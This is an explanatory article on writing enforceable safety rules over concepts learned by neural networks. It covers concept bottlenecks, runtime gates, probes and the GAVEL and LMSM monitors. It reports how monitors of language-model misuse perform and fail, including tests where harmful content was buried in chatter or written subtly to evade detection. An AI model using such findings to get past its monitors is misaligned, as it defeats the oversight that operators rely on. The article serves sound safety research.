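# Writing Enforceable Safety Rules over Concepts That a Neural Network Learned Itself

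## What a safety rule over learned concepts consists of

A safety rule for an AI system states what the system must not do, precisely enough for a computer to check. For a self-driving car, a rule might be "If there is a pedestrian or a red light, do not drive on". For a software assistant, it might be "Never email personal data to anyone off the approved list". To apply a rule, the computer needs a value for each of its terms, such as whether a pedestrian is there or whether an email contains personal data. The raw input is only pixels or characters, so these values often come from a neural network that has learned from examples how to compute them. Sometimes this is the same network whose behaviour the rule restricts.

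The rule's guarantee can then be no better than the learned values. Researchers disagree about how to respond. Some write rules over learned concepts and work on making those concepts trustworthy. Others prefer to compute the variables with hand-written code wherever database fields or tool-call arguments make this possible. Still others accept a learned concept only as evidence, with a measured error rate attached. The debate spans neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with formal logic, and runtime enforcement, a branch of computer security concerned with stopping a program before it breaks a policy.

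### Extractor, concepts, rule and gate

The driving rule has served for several years as a stock example. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) gives it as

(pedestrian ∨ red light) ⇒ stop

where ∨ means "or" and ⇒ means "implies". Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, apply it to a simplified version of BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images with labels for the correct driving action. There the arrow points both ways: the car must stop if a pedestrian or a red light is in view, and may proceed only and always when neither is. The one-way version is the safety rule proper. A car that stands still on an empty road violates only the two-way formula.

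A safety rule over learned concepts has four parts: concepts, an extractor, a formula and a gate. A concept is a property that a person can name and a formula can use as a variable, such as "pedestrian" or "red light". The extractor turns raw input, or the internal activity of a network, into values for the concepts. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a neural network takes one dashcam image and returns 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light. The formula, here "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian", combines these values. It can use rounded values, which give a red light, no pedestrian and the verdict "stop", or it can use the probabilities themselves. If the concepts are independent, the chance that neither a red light nor a pedestrian is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the formula gives "stop" a probability of 0.92. The gate checks a proposed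 action against the formula and allows the action, blocks it or replaces it. If the car's planner proposes to drive on, the gate substitutes a stop.

A safety rule about pedestrians needs a learned extractor because "pedestrian" is too hard to define by hand in terms of pixels. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) makes this argument for stop signs. A pixel-level definition would have to cover the shape, position, colour and angle of every possible stop sign, and anyone who could write it could program the detector directly, without machine learning. The argument holds for images and probably for most free text, but not where a variable is already a number in a record, as in a rule that caps bank transfers.

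The same parts appear in systems built around language models. GAVEL (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) is a framework that monitors a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it produces each token (a word or piece of a word). A classifier trained on these activations gives, for each token, the probability that each of a list of "cognitive elements" is active, such as "making a threat" or "payment processing". An element counts as present if it has appeared at any token within a window, which in the experiments usually spans the whole conversation. Rules are Boolean formulas over these elements. Under one rule aimed at phishing, the system refuses a request if the model is creating content for a user and that content directs someone to click, grant access or give personal information. When a rule fires, the system can stop the model, replace its output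 with a prepared response or steer its activations, but Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only the detection of violations.

A rule can also shape a system without a gate, through a training penalty for outputs that break it. The penalty pushes the network towards compliance, and after training the network runs on its own. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this sharply from enforcement. A penalty allows compliance to be traded against other goals and doesn't guarantee it on future inputs, whereas an explicit decision layer checks each output as it is produced. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) places the options on a scale from networks trained without any requirements, through soft constraints and layers that give forbidden outputs zero probability, to networks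 that satisfy a requirement by design. "Enforceable" here refers to the stricter part of that scale, where something can stop a proposed action before it takes effect.

### What a gate can enforce, and on what condition

A gate can enforce only safety properties. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) informally describes these as requirements that some "bad thing" does not happen. Formally, a rule is a safety property if every sequence of behaviour that violates it has a finite opening stretch, called a bad prefix, after which no continuation can satisfy the rule. The driving rule is a safety property because the car violates it as soon as it drives on with a red light in view, and nothing the car does later undoes the violation. "The car eventually reaches its destination" is not a safety property, because the car might still arrive however long it has been circling.

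A gate can enforce a safety property because it checks each step before it happens, including the step that would complete a bad prefix. It keeps a record of what has happened so far and blocks any proposed step that would turn an acceptable history into a bad prefix. The driving rule needs only the current image, so the record can be empty, but a daily limit on transfers needs a running total for each recipient. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* characterised the policies that a mechanism can enforce by monitoring execution. According to Basin's (2012) summary of the result, only safety properties can be enforced this way.

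The reason is easiest to follow in the proof that *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives for agents whose actions are irreversible. If a rule is not a safety property, some violating sequence has no bad prefix, meaning that every finite prefix could still continue into a compliant sequence. A gate that leaves compliant behaviour alone must therefore allow every step, and so it allows the whole violation. Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The gate cannot reverse a payment once it is made, and blocking the payment would interfere with an agent that was about to confirm.

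Blocking a software agent's email leaves the outside world as it was, but a car at speed keeps moving if it does nothing, so its gate must substitute a safe action early enough. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. Their gates, called shields, guard reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error. The researchers build a shield by treating the situation as a game between the system and its environment and computing the states from which the system can stay safe whatever the environment does. The shield then allows only actions that keep the system in those states. In one of their examples, a 100-litre water tank has an inlet valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once opened, while up to two litres flow in per second. The shield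 therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, although a level of 94 litres breaks no rule by itself. A gate for the driving rule would similarly need a model of braking distances.

A gate is sound if the resulting behaviour never contains a bad prefix, whatever actions the system proposes. A gate that blocks everything is also sound. For example, a gate that never lets a car move prevents it from running red lights. The theory therefore also requires what *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) calls transparency, which means that the gate must leave valid behaviour unaltered. By Ray's main theorem, a deterministic gate can meet both requirements exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory, and the right variables, to tell acceptable histories from bad ones.

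This theorem assumes that the variables' values are correct, which is why Ray calls them oracle predicates. The proof covers only what a gate can do with those values. Suppose a child in a dark coat steps into the road at dusk, the extractor returns "no pedestrian", and the gate lets the car drive on. The gate has applied the formula correctly to the values it received, so its soundness proof still holds, but the car has broken the rule as any person would understand it. Alshiekh and colleagues prove their shields correct under a similar assumption, that the labels attached to states and the simplified model of the environment are right. Their tank has a meter for its water level, but no such meter exists for "pedestrian" or "contains personal data". A gate that relies on a fallible extractor will therefore produce some misses, where a violation gets through, and some false blocks, where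 it stops something that complied with the rule.

### Concept bottleneck models

The most thoroughly studied way to build learned concepts into a network is the concept bottleneck model, which predicts named properties first and then the answer. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave it that name in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. The idea was older, and they cite face and animal recognition systems from 2009 that used it. They contributed a simple method for turning almost any modern network into such a model and a systematic comparison of ways to train it.

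The model has two stages. A concept encoder *g* predicts a value for each concept from the input *x*, and a label predictor *f* predicts the output from those values alone, so the model computes *f*(*g*(*x*)). Koh and colleagues build one by resizing a layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty that ties each unit to its concept. They tried this on knee x-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and joint-space narrowing to grade arthritis, and on bird photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour to identify which of 200 species was shown. A bottleneck model for driving would map a dashcam image to values for "pedestrian", "red light" and "green light", and those values to "stop" or "go". The neuro-symbolic version replaces the label predictor with a formula that a person wrote.

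Every training example carries an input, the true concept values and the true output. The two stages can learn from them in three ways:

- Independent training fits the encoder to the true concepts and, separately, fits the label predictor to the true outputs using the true concepts as its input. The two meet only when the model is in use, at which point the label predictor has to work with the encoder's imperfect predictions.
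- Sequential training fits the encoder first, then fits the label predictor to the encoder's predictions, so that it can adapt to their typical errors.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising the error on the output plus λ times the error on the concepts. As λ approaches zero the concepts stop mattering and an ordinary network results. A very large λ approximates sequential training.

Joint training lets the encoder adjust its concepts to improve the final answer. On the birds, the jointly trained model had a species error rate of 19.9%, compared with about 24% for the other two schemes and 17.5% for a standard network without concept training. On the x-rays, all three schemes did about as well as the standard network or slightly better. Adjusting the concepts can improve accuracy, but it also creates a risk for a safety rule, because the adjusted concepts may no longer match their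 names.

What the concept stage passes to the label predictor matters as much as how the stages are trained. The label predictor receives hard concepts as 0 or 1, and soft concepts as probabilities, raw scores or whole vectors. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes how a model produces hard concepts. It computes a probability for each concept, compares it with a threshold and passes on only the resulting bit. If the concepts are mutually exclusive, it picks the most probable one. At the other extreme, concept embedding models predict two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and give the label predictor a mixture of the two, weighted by the concept's probability (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, 2025). A vector can carry far more information than a yes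 or no, which is all the driving rule needs for each concept.

An intervention overwrites a concept's value inside the model and reruns the label predictor. A radiologist who recognises that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image can set "bone spur" to absent and read off the new grade. With hard concepts, this means replacing a 1 with a 0. Where the label predictor takes raw scores, there is no obvious replacement value, and for the birds Koh and colleagues used the 5th percentile of the training scores for "absent" and the 95th for "present". They also stress that an intervention changes only a value in the model. Swelling may help to predict arthritis without causing it, in which case correcting the model's value for swelling improves the predicted grade, but treating the swelling would not change the arthritis.

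Interventions on single concepts work cleanly only because the bottleneck is the sole route from input to output. In some networks, a separate path produces the answer without using the predicted concepts, so overwriting a concept changes nothing. If the answer depends on both the concepts and the raw image, information about a pedestrian in the image can still counteract the overwritten value.

### Where the concepts come from

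In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the concepts in advance and label them in the training data. This is the most direct way to tie a variable to its name, but labelling can be expensive. Marconato and colleagues note that neuro-symbolic systems in practice usually train on output labels alone, and only the rule links those labels to the concepts. A driving system trained this way gets a "stop" or "go" label for each image, but no label for whether the image contains pedestrians.

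Existing large networks, especially language models, rarely have a bottleneck, and retraining them to add one is seldom practical. The usual alternative is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a concept from the activations of a finished network. People still supply labelled examples, but these train only the probe. *GAVEL* uses this kind of detector. To get activations for "making a threat", Rozenfeld and colleagues collect hundreds of threatening sentences, instruct the language model to think about making threats while revising each one, and record its activations as it writes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google's family of language models, describes a simpler arrangement in which a probe reads one middle layer and a score above a threshold can trigger a measure against misuse.

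A probe shows that a concept is readable from the network, but a bottleneck offers more. Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes to their standard networks and got an average error of about 9% on the bird attributes, compared with 3% when they read the attributes off a bottleneck model. They also point out that finding a combination of units that predicts a concept does not show how to change that concept alone. A probe also returns a score, and someone has to set a threshold to turn that score into a truth value. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold chosen on one dataset did not carry over to another.

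When features are discovered without labels, the variable exists before it has a name. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of many features, with only a few active at once. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defines a feature as one of the numbers that represent an input, and calls it interpretable if its values track the presence or absence of a single concept. The hidden layer can have more than 100,000 units, too many to name by hand. The common method, according to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026), is to collect the texts or images that activate a unit and ask a language model what they share. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) builds a concept bottleneck from features named this way, after discarding those that a language model scored as poor concepts.

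This is attractive for exploring an unfamiliar network but awkward for a safety rule because, as Rozenfeld and colleagues point out, nothing guarantees that the features will include the one the rule needs. The driving rule requires "pedestrian", but a sparse autoencoder might return "person on a pavement", "legs in motion" and "zebra crossing" instead.

### Three uses of a concept in a rule

So far the concept has mostly served as a trigger. When its value crosses a threshold, the formula becomes true and the gate blocks or replaces the action. A trigger must be accurate about the world on the inputs that actually arrive, including any crafted to fool it. It doesn't need any connection to how the controlled network makes decisions, so a pedestrian detector on a separate camera could serve as one.

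Before a system goes into use, a concept can also serve as a premise in a proof about its label predictor. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that makes such proofs possible. The model learns a small set of logical rules, each of which requires some concepts to be present, requires others to be absent and ignores the rest. For each input, a neural network selects one rule, and the model evaluates that rule with plain logic. Because the set is finite, standard software can turn it into a single formula, treat the selection as unknown, and check whether a property holds whichever rule the network selects.

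Suppose a driving model of this design had learned two rules for "go". The first requires no pedestrian and no red light, and the second requires a green light and no pedestrian. The checker would confirm that the model never goes when "pedestrian" is 1, since both rules require no pedestrian. It would reject the claim that the model never goes when "red light" is 1, because the second rule allows "go" if the extractor reports red and green lights together and no pedestrian, as it might at a junction with several signals.

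Such a proof covers every combination of concept values, far more than testing can, but it does not cover images. In a related approach, Xie and colleagues use a separately trained network as the premise. If this detector reports a stop sign, the driving network must decelerate. When the detector misses a sign, the condition is false and the property holds trivially. They therefore advise training the detector on different data from the driving network, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same images. When a concept is used as a premise rather than a trigger, the label predictor must receive only the values that the proof ranges over, because a proof about zeros and ones does not apply to a predictor that runs on richer signals.

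The remaining use of a concept is as a handle for correcting the network's behaviour. An operator, or the gate itself, overwrites the concept, for instance by setting "pedestrian" to 1 when a second sensor has detected someone, and relies on the network to brake as a result. Steering a language model's activations is a looser version of this. For this use, the network's output has to depend on the concept and respond to changes in it as the concept's name suggests, which even perfect accuracy does not guarantee.

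Whether a learned concept can support these uses depends on leakage, completeness, intervention and meaning. A concept leaks if its value, say 0.9 for "red light", conveys anything beyond the red light, such as a hint about the correct action that the label predictor has learned to exploit. Leakage matters most for proofs. Completeness is whether the whole list of concepts covers what matters for safety. A rule over pedestrians and traffic lights has no variable for a fallen tree, so the car could drive into one even with the most accurate extractor and a perfectly sound gate. Intervention is whether overwriting a concept changes what the network does. If it doesn't, the concept is useless as a handle. Meaning is whether the concept represents what its name says, which matters for every use and can't be established by good driving alone. A network that classifies pedestrians as "red light"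 still stops whenever it should and satisfies the formula every time, a failure that Marconato and colleagues call a reasoning shortcut.

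## The case for rules over learned concepts

Rules over learned concepts are most attractive where nobody can define the variable in code, as with "pedestrian" or "winning a lonely person's trust to ask for money". Anyone who tried to code the second would end up with a list of suspicious phrases, which a competent fraudster would avoid. But people recognise this behaviour when they see it, and a network can learn a concept from the examples they supply.

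The network has often already learned much of what a detector needs. A language model that can write a convincing romance scam presumably has some representation of the difference between flattery and a request for a gift card. The detector only has to find that representation, and a few hundred examples may be enough.

The usual alternative to a rule is a classifier trained on a large dataset of some broad kind of misuse. Rozenfeld and colleagues object that such classifiers are imprecise, slow to change and opaque. One trained on hate speech will flag harmless discussions of ethnic cultures, a new company policy requires a new dataset, and after a false alarm nobody can tell which part of the text caused it. A rule is instead a formula over named concepts. Training detectors for "threat" and "taxation" takes examples and computing time, but once they exist, anyone can quickly write "threat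 and taxation" to catch a fake tax inspector, and anyone else can read, dispute or delete that rule. Rozenfeld and colleagues take the idea from computer security, where defenders have long shared detection rules for tools such as Snort, which inspects network traffic.

### Rules proved before deployment

A rule that a person can read is also one that software can check. The model of Debot and colleagues, the Concept-based Memory Reasoner, uses a neural network to pick one rule from a short learned list for each input, so its whole label predictor amounts to a single propositional formula:

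y ⇔ ⋁ⱼ [ (s = j) ∧ ⋀ᵢ ( (rᵢⱼ = I) ∨ ( (rᵢⱼ = P ⇒ cᵢ) ∧ (rᵢⱼ = N ⇒ ¬cᵢ) ) ) ]

Here y is the output, s is the number of the selected rule, cᵢ is the value of concept i, and rᵢⱼ is the role of concept i in rule j: required to be present (P), required to be absent (N) or irrelevant (I). The formula states that y is true exactly when the selected rule has all its conditions met. Training fixes the roles, so only s and the concept values remain unknown. For the earlier driving example, with its two learned rules for "go", the formula shrinks to

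go ⇔ (s = 1 ∧ ¬pedestrian ∧ ¬red light) ∨ (s = 2 ∧ green light ∧ ¬pedestrian)

A model checker tests the property "if there is a pedestrian, do not go" by searching for values that satisfy the formula but violate the property. Three concepts and two rules give 2³ × 2 = 16 cases, and none violates the property. Debot and colleagues used a simple checker that goes through the cases, and they note that standard verification tools can be used instead when there are too many.

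The checker treats the selection as unknown, which matters because the selecting network sees the raw input and can select any rule. Debot and colleagues prove that the network can produce any answer, whatever the concepts are, if it has three rules to choose from: one that is always true, one that requires every concept and one that forbids every concept. The rules would then place no constraint on the answer. The check catches this when the property is a prohibition. For example, an always-true rule for "go" permits driving on with a pedestrian in view, so a property that forbids this fails the check. A prohibition that passes holds whichever rule the network selects.

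Obligations are much harder to prove. Suppose the model predicts "stop" instead, and the property is "if there is a pedestrian, stop". The selector might choose a rule that requires a red light. If there is a pedestrian but no red light, the model would then fail to predict "stop", so the check would almost always fail. Someone who wants a proof should therefore have the network predict the dangerous action and prove when the rules exclude it.

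Debot and colleagues verified only modest properties. On a task of adding two handwritten digits, they checked that no rule relies on one image showing two different digits at once. On a collection of celebrity photographs, they checked that the model never predicts wavy hair for someone whose "bald" concept is 1. They leave safety-critical uses to later work. Making the model checkable reduced its accuracy only slightly. On the photographs, it was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 65.7% for an unrestricted network and about 50% for ordinary bottleneck models with the same concepts.

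It also stayed accurate when concepts were missing. With the concepts for the digits 0 and 1 removed, its accuracy on the addition task was still 95.5%, while a bottleneck model with a neural label predictor fell from 97.4% to 72.5%. The selector compensated by using the image directly. This bypasses the concepts, but a proved prohibition still holds because the proof never relied on the selector.

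What the proof does assume is that the concepts are hard and that a 1 for "pedestrian" means a pedestrian.

### Comparing concepts inside an existing classifier

The memory reasoner has to be trained from scratch on images with a label for every concept. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from an existing image classifier and takes the concepts from a second network, CLIP. CLIP was trained on captioned images to place a picture and its caption close together in a shared 512-dimensional space. Captions such as "a photo of a metallic object" give a direction in that space for "metallic", so nobody has to label images for it.

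Their specification language, Con-spec, is built on a strength predicate. The statement "wheels > ears" is true of an image if "wheels" is more strongly present in it than "ears". To compute a concept's strength, the researchers translate the classifier's internal summary of the image, *w*, into CLIP's space with a learned linear map, *Mw* + *d*. They then measure the cosine of the angle between the result and the concept's direction. The cosine is larger when the two are more closely aligned. A rule can combine such comparisons with the classifier's output, as in "if the prediction is truck, then wheels > ears". A classifier that satisfies this rule at least doesn't predict "truck" when its internal summary looks more like ears than wheels.

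Comparisons need no threshold, and they are also quick to check. Both cosines divide by the length of the same translated vector, so that length cancels and leaves a linear inequality. The classifier in the case study, a ResNet18 that sorts images into ten classes, ends in a single linear layer. The solver therefore only has to search for a summary vector that this layer labels "truck" and that is at least as close to "ears" as to "wheels". The search took at most a few seconds per rule.

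The solver must be told which summary vectors to consider, however, and this proved difficult because nobody has an exact mathematical description of the vectors that come from real photographs. Mangal and colleagues drew a box around the vectors of the images that the classifier had labelled "truck", bounded by the smallest and largest observed value of each number. Such a box also contains many combinations that no photograph would produce. The rules held only in small regions, after the researchers had divided each class into tighter boxes. In a few of these boxes, every rule held only because the box contained a single point.

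A successful proof here shows that, for every summary vector in a given box that the classifier labels "truck", the vector scores higher for wheels than for ears. Applying it to new images assumes that their vectors fall in the box, which a monitor could check, and that CLIP's directions and the linear map match what people mean by the words. Mangal and colleagues tested the second assumption statistically. They derived 522 comparisons from human annotations, such as "wheels > wings" for trucks, and measured how often each held on test images of the right class. For trucks, most held at high rates, except those involving "text". The map between the two networks was still imperfect. In one case, CLIP recognised a plane, but the classifier's summary of the same image was identified as a ship when translated into CLIP's space.

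Two further limits matter for the driving rule. Con-spec has no direct way to state that a pedestrian is present. It counts a concept as present when it is stronger than a list of other concepts, usually irrelevant ones, so whether a pedestrian counts as present depends on which concepts the rule's writer chose to list. Also, the reported proofs run from the prediction to the concepts ("if truck, then wheels"), whereas a safety rule runs from the concepts to the action. Mangal and colleagues also tried rules in that direction but do not report the results.

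### Using a second network as the definition

The first of these proofs starts from the concept values and the second from an internal summary, rather than from the pixels. Xie and colleagues do start from the pixels, because they define the concept with a separate stop-sign detector, which they call a specification network.

To prove that the driving network decelerates whenever the detector reports a sign, the researchers translate both networks into logic, neuron by neuron. Each neuron gets a variable for its output and a constraint that defines how the output is computed. For the most common type of neuron, the output equals the weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Together, the constraints describe exactly what the two networks compute on the same image. The researchers then add the statement "the detector outputs yes and the driving network does not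 decelerate", and use a solver to search for pixel values that satisfy both the statement and the constraints. If none exist, the property holds for every possible image. Otherwise, the solver returns an image for which it fails.

This is the strongest guarantee of the three, but it has been demonstrated only on tiny networks. For the traffic-sign experiments, Xie and colleagues shrank the images to 16 by 16 pixels. The main network had three hidden layers of 12 neurons each, and the detector had three layers of five. They tested a simpler property related to the stop-sign one, that whenever the detector outputs a given class, the main network does too. They proved this for all ten sign classes they tried, but on handwritten digits, every check that finished found a counterexample. They had not trained the networks to satisfy the property, and they suspect that the signs passed because the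 images were so coarse.

The approach is appealingly general because anything a network can learn to recognise can serve as a predicate in a rule. Xie and colleagues use this to address the problem with Con-spec. They train an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, on ordinary images. It reproduces familiar images well and strange ones badly, so "the autoencoder reproduces this image closely" can stand in for "this is a realistic image". A rule can then require good behaviour on realistic images only. This stand-in is also learned, and the proof is about what the detector and the autoencoder accept.

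### Rules over what a language model is doing

Nobody can yet run such proofs on a language model with billions of parameters, so the alternative is to check rules while the model writes. GAVEL, the activation-monitoring framework of Rozenfeld and colleagues, is the fullest worked example. Its vocabulary has 23 cognitive elements. Seven are directives to the user, such as "click or enter", "provide or give" and "send or transfer". Three are tasks, namely creating content, building (false) trust and writing database queries. Six are behaviours, including threatening, engaging emotionally and posing as a human. The other seven are topics, including taxation, payment tools and personal information.

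A single small detector covers all 23 elements. Its input is the attention outputs of the model's middle and later layers, which carry information to each token from the tokens before it. These outputs gave an average detection rate of 95.5%, against 82.3% for the other activations the researchers tried. The detector is a recurrent network that processes five tokens at a time and gives each element its own probability, so one token can count as both "building trust" and "payment tools". Rozenfeld and colleagues trained it on 300 short examples per element, each meant to show only that element.

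The phishing rule shows how the parts fit together. The formula is

create content ∧ (click or enter ∨ provide or give ∨ personal information)

(A more readable version of the rule uses "grant" instead of "provide or give".) Suppose a user asks for a text message that appears to come from a bank. As the model drafts it, "create content" crosses its threshold and GAVEL sets that element to 1 for the rest of the window. When the draft reaches "tap the link below to confirm your details", "click or enter" also becomes 1. Both sides of the ∧ are now true, so the rule fires. If another user asks how phishing works, the answer may well mention card numbers and passwords, which can set "personal information" to 1. But as long as the model is explaining phishing rather than drafting a message, "create content" should stay at 0 and the rule should not fire.

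The formula also has an obvious weakness. It doesn't refer to deception, so a shop's newsletter with a "click here" button satisfies it. The two elements don't have to occur together either, because the window usually spans the whole conversation. A poem at the beginning and installation help ("click Next") at the end would be enough. Supporters of readable rules can fairly count it in their favour that anyone can find this flaw by reading one line, whereas nobody could find it by reading the weights of a phishing classifier. An operator could tighten the rule by adding "∧ build trust" without retraining anything, though the stricter rule would miss more phishing. Only an element outside the existing 23 would require new examples and a retrained detector, and even then the language model would not change.

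### How well GAVEL recognises misuse

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse: phishing, attacks on databases, reinforcing delusions, anti-LGBTQ content, racist content, election propaganda, and scams involving a fake tax authority, a fake romance or a fake online shop. For each kind, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 misuse dialogues of 7 to 18 exchanges, and GPT-5 checked them. The researchers set aside 50 of the 150 for choosing thresholds. They also generated 500 harmless dialogues per kind on closely related subjects. For racist content, for example, these included questions about the history of an ethnic group. A detector that had learned only the topic would wrongly flag these harmless dialogues.

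With Mistral-7B as the underlying model, GAVEL's average balanced accuracy on this test (the mean of its success rates on harmful and harmless dialogues) was 96%, and no category had more than 2% false alarms. A classifier trained on the same activations to recognise whole categories of misuse reached 92%, but it raised false alarms on 35% of the harmless dialogues in the phishing category. Composing a rule from smaller concepts appears to help when the harmless cases look a lot like the harmful ones.

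On general conversations, however, GAVEL raised false alarms on 0.8% of dialogues from DialogueSum, a collection of everyday conversations, but on 8.8% of those from UltraChat, a collection of chats with an AI assistant. The whole-category classifier did better on UltraChat, flagging only 3% of the dialogues. One likely reason GAVEL did worse there than on the matched dialogues is that those test a rule against near misses its designers thought of, while an open-ended chat is checked against all nine rules at once and may combine content creation, clicking and payments innocently. The near-zero figures also depend on the set-up. A separate comparison of detector inputs lists false-alarm rates of 14% for the online-shop scams and 9% for racism. An operator can trade false blocks against misses by scoring each rule continuously. For a rule that needs every element, GAVEL's score is the geometric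 mean of the elements' probabilities, so one missing element lowers the score considerably (probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3).

The claim that the model already represents these concepts has better support. The training examples were all in English, yet GAVEL detected 95% to 97% of misuse in Spanish and 86% to 98% in Mandarin in the four categories that the researchers translated. A detector that relied on English wording could not do this. The researchers also used the same examples to train detectors for three other models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

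Monitoring activations also helped against attempts to hide the misuse in the text. When Rozenfeld and colleagues buried the harmful content in harmless chatter, GAVEL caught 99% of the election propaganda and 86% of the tax scams, while GPT-4, judging the text, caught 15% of the propaganda and none of the scams. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one might do much better. But when the researchers told the model to avoid detection by writing subtly, GAVEL caught 71% of the tax scams and GPT-4 caught 91%. They did not test attacks aimed at the detector, in which someone looks for wording that carries out the scam without triggering the elements.

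In the most informative external test, an automated tool generated the rules and elements from descriptions of existing datasets. Detection was 91% to 98% on hate speech and political content but 76% on phishing, compared with about 95% on the researchers' own phishing dialogues.

### Applying a rule and recognising harm are separate problems

AI companies already run simple versions of these rules on live traffic. A probe with a threshold is the smallest possible rule over a learned concept, with one variable and no connectives. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes such probes, and *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) cites it and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* as evidence that providers use such signals in production. Probes are attractive largely because they need little extra computation. They reuse numbers that the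 model computes anyway, whereas a guard model is a second network that has to process all the text again to check it. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, a guard model added 9.6% to the running time and a policy built on probes added 3.7%.

Reports from production don't explain how the serving system makes sure that each score leads to the right action. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from whether the score detects harm. Their framework, LMSM, borrows its design from the Linux kernel, where fixed checkpoints apply whatever security policy the administrator has installed. In LMSM, a "backend" turns activations into named scores, a policy specifies which scores to read and when, and a shared path carries out the policy. Developers can replace a probe with a better one without changing that path.

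The path has to keep each score with its own request. This is difficult because a serving engine processes many users' requests in one batch, and a request's row in the batch can change whenever another request finishes. The path also has to confirm that the checks ran, since engines skip and reorder computation for speed. LMSM records whether each request's evaluation was completed, failed or was never reached. It holds back the response until it has recorded this, and it refuses the request if the evaluation failed.

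In 37,488 test requests, Zhang and colleagues found no score or decision that had reached the wrong request. They then stored the scores by batch row instead of by request and stopped clearing them for new requests, without changing the probes or thresholds. This changed 904 of 1,704 decisions, and the service released responses to 878 harmful requests that it would otherwise have refused. Measuring a detector's accuracy offline would not have revealed this problem.

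For the main results, the researchers trained probes to recognize 15 kinds of harmful content from the activations of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and applied the rules once, after the 64th generated token. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded fell from 39.4% to 3.3%. HarmBench's own classifier, used as a second judge, gave higher rates but a similar drop, from 50.1% to 8.4%. On XSTest, which consists of safe questions that sound dangerous, wrongful refusals rose from 0.8% to 3.1%. The policy also intervened on 2.2% of ordinary requests, none of them mathematics or programming tasks. Answers shorter than 64 tokens are never checked, so the operator has to decide in advance whether to release or refuse them.

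The rules that Zhang and colleagues built from features nobody had trained for safety are more relevant to this argument. They took a published sparse autoencoder for Gemma-3-4B and a published transcoder for Qwen3-4B. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it reproduces a layer's output from the layer's input. Using examples of harmful and harmless prompts, they picked 15 of the transcoder's 163,840 features and 15 of the autoencoder's 262,144. Each rule uses a few of these features and fires when enough of them exceed their thresholds. The table shows the share of prompts on which each rule fired, first for HarmBench prompts in the rule's own category and then for the safe prompts in XSTest.

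| Rule | Transcoder, own category | Transcoder, safe prompts | Sparse autoencoder, own category | Sparse autoencoder, safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 58% | 3% | 52% | 1% |
| Cybercrime | 89% | 2% | 90% | 9% |
| Illegal activity | 52% | 3% | 33% | 4% |
| Misinformation | 61% | 1% | 71% | 9% |

Seven of the eight rules fired most often on their own category. The exception was the autoencoder's rule for illegal activity, which fired more often on chemical and biological prompts (37%). One of the best rules, the transcoder's rule for cybercrime, cut successful cybercrime requests from 46.5% to 1.0% when used alone. The autoencoder's chemical and biological rule cut successful requests in its category only from 46.3% to 25.9%, too small a reduction for a sole safeguard against weapons advice. Zhang and colleagues conclude that published features suit the targets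 they already capture and that operators should train probes for the rest. They did not test these rules against attackers who adapt to the particular detector, and they note that such attackers succeeded in earlier work.

The named rules do give operators the promised control. LMSM holds each response until it is complete, so operators can record one run without enforcement and work out what any selection of rules would have refused. Zhang and colleagues used this to test rules against requests for the text of books and songs, which a service may want to refuse but safety training doesn't cover. Every rule caught at least 92% of the requests it was meant for, and none flagged more than 2% of the rest. Three of the four rules barely affected the safe prompts. The transcoder's rule for books raised wrongful refusals by seven points, but an operator who doesn't need it can switch it off and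 keep the other five transcoder rules.

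## The case for extracting the variables by hand-written code

Learned concepts make violations rarer but cannot rule them out. Even if a probe catches 99% of forbidden payments, an attacker who can keep trying needs to get only one through. A gate that reads the recipient and the amount from the payment request and compares them with a list and a limit has no learned detector for an attacker to fool. Critics of learned variables conclude that a rule gives a guarantee only if hand-written code computes its variables from data the system already holds.

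Hong, She and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University make this case in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) for companies whose AI agents act on their behalf. One leaked patient database or irreversible transaction can do severe damage, so such a company needs to know that certain actions cannot happen, even when someone is trying to cause them. A better model, or a second model that reviews the first one's actions, lowers the rate of violations but gives no reason to believe the rate is zero. Rules in the prompt are weaker still. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls them "Pretty Please" requests, which can guide a model but do not enforce anything.

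### Shields built from a model of the environment

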